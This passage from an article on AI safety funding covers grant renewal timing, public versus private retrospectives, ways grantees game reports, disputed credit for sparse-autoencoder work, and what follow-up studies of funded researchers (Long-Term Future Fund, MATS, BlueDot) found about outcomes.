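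Starting 127 days before a grant ends on 30 June means starting on 23 February. The invented researcher would then have just released the dataset and would not yet know that the probe had failed. On a short grant, the case for renewal has to start when there is still little evidence. The grantee can fill in the table from the first week, send half a page when the application opens, and update it when something changes. On a three-month grant, the slower timetable is longer than the grant, so the grantee needs savings or another source of income to cover the gap.

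A renewal that arrives late may not cover expenses from the gap between grants. Coefficient Giving does not let institutions charge expenses from before a grant's official start date. When its animal welfare team declines to renew a renewable grant, it often funds one more year to ease the transition, but independent AI safety researchers may not get the same.

Such estimates can be unreliable, as the Long-Term Future Fund's history shows. Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, put the response time at about a month for the median applicant and two months on average, and called this "obviously very bad". One commenter complained that the fund was missing its own eight-week target and that applicants had to send repeated emails to learn what was happening. That year the fund had also put on hold roughly the weakest 40 per cent of the grants above its bar,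 because it did not know how much money it would have (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023). Cadenza reapplied a month after its funding ran out, so even a reply at the median speed would have left it without that income for two months.

Former grantees can now apply to places including Lightcone Commons and EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone Commons planned to make recommendations two months after applications for its first round closed on 23 August 2026, and expected to finish its second round in January 2027. EA Funds has not promised response times for the Transformative AI Fund and has warned of longer waits in the first few months.

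### Publishing the report or sending it privately

A public retrospective can reach funders who have never heard of the grantee, which matters more now that the Long-Term Future Fund has closed. It can also help other applicants. The engineer with the upskilling grant published the full application, including the sum requested, after at least three people asked about the details. Readers may also offer help or criticism. The organiser of the failed programme received encouragement and a suggestion for handling feedback better.

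But a grantee may need to tell the funder privately about an illness or a conflict with a collaborator, and some research details could help people do harm if they became public. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 25 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees asked it to publish their grants anonymously, and 13 asked it not to publish them at all. In Zhang and colleagues, Linch Zhang gives the personal view that some people probably wanted anonymity only because having a public funder can be a nuisance. Zhang found this understandable in each case but thought it left everyone else less well informed; another manager disagreed. The EA Funds team now plans to list grants publicly by default, with exceptions agreed with the grantee for work that requires privacy.

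Most grantees can write two versions of the report. The public one contains the table of outputs, the negative results and the lessons. The private one adds the accounts, personal circumstances and frank comments about other people. The two should agree on what failed, since an evaluator may well read both. Grantees who only have time for one should start with the private version, because the fund manager needs it by a particular date and the public version can be published later.

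## Where reports and retrospectives mislead

When a grantee publishes a successful application or report, other applicants can copy its structure and tone without having done comparable work. They can also learn what a fund's managers like to read from the fund's write-ups. This is called goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Once people know which measure decides an outcome, they try to score well on it, and it becomes a worse guide to what it was supposed to track.

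### Writing for the evaluator

If grant managers count papers, a grantee can split one result into three papers. A grantee can also fake candour by admitting to a late start while leaving out the experiment that undermined the main result.

In 2023 Zhang said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund regularly changed its evaluators to limit goodharting, and that the Long-Term Future Fund did much less about it. Zhang expected the Long-Term Future Fund's openness to make gaming easier, but thought the transparency was worth it. Changing evaluators also has a drawback, since a new evaluator is easier to mislead about what the grantee originally promised.

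Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, complained that EA Funds published its reasons for making grants but not their outcomes. A fund manager replied that grantees submitted progress reports every six months, and that these were useful when the same people applied again. The first report on a six-month stipend would therefore have been due at about the time the money ran out. The fund published only occasional summaries of these reports, so outsiders could rarely compare the reports with the work.

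One commenter suggested a form on which grantees would see their original application and say how well they had met its aims, with a person auditing a random sample of the answers. Another doubted that self-assessment could be made trustworthy and preferred outside reviews, even cursory ones that only established whether the project had happened. A fund that makes 250 grants a year could audit 12 of them with 48 hours of work, at four hours each. But so few audits would deter exaggeration only if the penalty were serious, such as ruling out renewal.

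A funder can also pay in stages against agreed criteria. The fund manager who replied to Nicolae wanted to do more of this, but warned that it could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application. Staged payment also gives the grantee a reason to keep to the plan after a better option appears.

Language models have made fluent writing weaker evidence that a grantee can think clearly. Some funders outside AI safety now ask applicants to disclose their use of generative AI. Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* requires this, with some exceptions, and NLnet, which funds open-source projects, requires it even for drafting and translation. But an evaluator can't tell from a disclosure whose ideas are in the text. A short call in which the grantee has to explain the results is a better test.

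### Disputed credit

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Logan Smith $40,000 for six months to create language-model tools to help alignment researchers, but Zhang and colleagues praised the grant for work on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often match a feature to a recognisable concept, which makes the model easier to interpret.

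Anthropic published similar research. Zhang, who wrote the entry and admitted not being an expert, thought the work on sparse autoencoders by the independent researchers and Anthropic included some of the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability in 2023. Zhang also believed that Anthropic later hired some of the researchers the fund had supported.

A senior figure in technical AI safety who read a private draft strongly disagreed. This person argued that the two groups published at around the same time, but only Anthropic provided enough evidence to make the work worth extending. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and printed it below the original claim.

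If Anthropic would have published the method anyway, the grant may have added little to it, even if the independent work was excellent. The grant could still have mattered a great deal to the researchers' careers. A grantee who wants credit for both needs separate evidence for each. Publication dates and later work that builds on the grantee's version can help show a contribution to the method, and a statement from the new employer might help show an effect on careers. It also helps to send the draft to the person most likely to object.

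Credit is even harder to trace in public outreach. One of the fund's managers pointed out that a popular game about an AI that makes paperclips had attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. Neither the manager nor another person in the discussion had surveyed the players. The manager knew of nobody who had gone into technical safety work because of the game. The other person knew several people who had picked up safety ideas from it, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000.

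### Evaluators with little time

In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was making about 250 grants a year with roughly 1.5 full-time-equivalent staff. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by its outgoing chair (Bergal, 2023), reports 878 applications in the year to March 2023, up from 211 in 2020. If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, the staff had about three hours per application, including correspondence.

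Most managers had other jobs and generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week for the fund. In the 2023 question session with Zhang, one manager said that a single person evaluated the vast majority of applications before the chair did a quick check. According to another answer, two or three people usually evaluated each application, and more did so for large or borderline grants.

An evaluator in a hurry may accept a confident summary without opening the links, or may skip the report and rely on the applicant's reputation. A former manager who commented on Bergal's post said that managers relied heavily on personal networks and other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. That helped people seeking renewals while the fund existed.

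The fund's own records were thin too. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) recommended the fund to donors but found that the fund needed to record more and better reasoning about its grants. It attributed this mainly to the difficulty of keeping up with applications. If the first manager never wrote down what they expected from a grant, a second manager can't compare the results with those expectations at renewal.

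More staff time is the obvious remedy, and the Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head and is hiring an associate. It is too early to know whether that will be enough. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page says the organisation has not evaluated the new fund and does not apply its verdict on the old fund to it. Larger funders also have to sort applications quickly. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports that 111 of 474 applications from organisations went on to a more in-depth review.

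### Which retrospectives get written

Grantees with good news have more reason to write in public. The software engineer's retrospective on an upskilling grant ends with a place in a research programme, and other accounts end with a research post the author wants people to read. Zhang and colleagues also chose which grants to highlight based partly on how interesting they found them.

Suppose 40 of 100 grantees succeed and half of them publish a retrospective, while only one in ten of the other 60 does. Readers will find 26 retrospectives, 20 of which (77 per cent) describe a success.

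rmoehn (2020), in *I'm leaving AI alignment*, wrote one of the rarer kind. This LessWrong user had a bachelor's degree in computer science, lived in southern Japan, and spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher. Paul Christiano, an established researcher in the field, funded nine months of the work between January 2019 and January 2020. rmoehn wrote software, defined 23 possible research projects and ran experiments on one of them, but concedes that the results were not obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to continue. The Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Foundation Fund then both turned rmoehn down. AI Safety Camp, a research programme, had accepted rmoehn and chosen rmoehn's proposal for one of its teams, but there was no money to live on while it ran. rmoehn left to look for software work.

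The post blames gaps in mathematics and machine learning, poor use of time, and too few relationships with people who could have vouched for the author. The last explanation is partly a guess about the funds' reasoning, and the Long-Term Future Fund rarely gave rejected applicants feedback. rmoehn also revised the lessons later, and a funder reading a report from the last week of a grant would miss such revisions. In March 2020 rmoehn thought the biggest strategic mistake was chasing results before learning the basics. By December rmoehn thought doing projects might have been fine, but they should all have been in one area.

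After leaving research, rmoehn coordinated applications for another AI Safety Camp. rmoehn's profile beside the LessWrong copy of *I'm leaving AI alignment* mentions projects "we're sponsoring" through Ashgro, the organisation that administered Robert Miles's 2023–24 grant. So rmoehn seems to have returned to the field in a supporting role, which a follow-up in 2020 would have missed.

Critics have the opposite bias, because a striking failure makes a better post. Nicolae chose as an example a $100,000 grant from 2022 for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no trace of the game. The manager who had evaluated the grant agreed it looked bad in retrospect. However, the manager who described the six-monthly reports believed the grantee had put in the promised hours,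 which nobody could have learned from a web search. Nicolae mentioned many other disappointing grants, a lot of them worse, but gave no count, so readers can't tell from the post how common they were.

### What systematic follow-up has found

Rating every grant from a given period avoids both biases. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) came close to doing this. It covered 23 grants from two funding rounds, at least two years after the money was awarded, but left out five others, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

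| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

The six grants with very little information account for 36 per cent of the money. Of the other 17, 11 (65 per cent) did at least as well as expected. Across all 23, that share could be from 48 to 74 per cent, depending on how those six turned out.

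Sempere worked mostly from brief online searches and was at first inclined to treat missing results as failures. Follow-up on some of the grants showed that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A public page listing everything a grant produced would prevent that mistake with almost no effort from the grantee.

Sempere kept most of the individual ratings private, partly because a mistaken rating could harm someone, so readers can't check them. One of the two published examples is a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow. Sempere judged it to be as successful as expected, but relied largely on the organiser's own account. An outside review that relies on self-reports can repeat their errors.

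Only one of the grants in that sample was for upskilling, which later became a common use of the fund's money. The fund's managers said they were evaluating upskilling grants, with outside groups involved to reduce bias, and expected to publish the results eventually. They do not appear to have published them, and *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* does not mention the evaluation. An informal check of about 18 early-career grantees, which took less than 20 minutes, found at least 14 doing clearly relevant work. This result is encouraging, but nobody has explained how those 18 were chosen.

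The most detailed follow-up of people on short-term funding comes from MATS, a research training programme. In spring 2024, 36 of its scholars began a four-month extension to continue their projects. They needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and independent funding, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. About 75 per cent published their research in some form, including blog posts and code. MATS reports the share with peer-reviewed papers inconsistently, as 57 per cent of those who published anything (about 43 per cent of the cohort) and as 57 per cent of the whole cohort.

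About five months after the extension, 11 of the 18 MATS scholars who answered a follow-up (61 per cent) were working full-time on AI safety and 3 (17 per cent) had not found employment. Another 18 scholars did not answer, so the share of all 36 in full-time safety work could be anywhere from 31 to 81 per cent. MATS acknowledges the small sample and the risk that the respondents were unrepresentative. A third of the respondents were doing independent research, so some of those counted as working full-time on AI safety may have been looking for their next grant.

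Even a complete survey could not have shown what the funding caused. Mentors and funders had chosen people who already looked likely to do well, and MATS reports no outcomes for the 14 applicants it did not accept. If 61 per cent of them had also gone into full-time safety work, the extension would seem to have made little difference to employment. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which reports a later survey of 123 alumni, warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and that their views of what MATS did for them are subjective.

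BlueDot Impact's *2022 ai alignment course impact* comes closer to estimating what would have happened without the course, because it uses what people wrote beforehand. Of 342 alumni, 123 were working roughly full-time on AI safety, compared with 18 when the course began. Of the 105 who had moved into the field, 85 had already wanted to, and the course mainly helped them get there sooner. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of them would otherwise be doing something else. The course may therefore have changed the direction of fewer than 20 careers, even though 105 alumni entered the field.

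A grantmaking fund could do the same with its old applications, which usually describe the applicant's plans. It could also compare people who scored just above its funding bar with people who scored just below it, since the two groups should be similar apart from the money. Davis's doubts about learning much from any single grant would matter less here, because luck tends to average out over hundreds of applicants. No AI safety funder appears to have published such a comparison.
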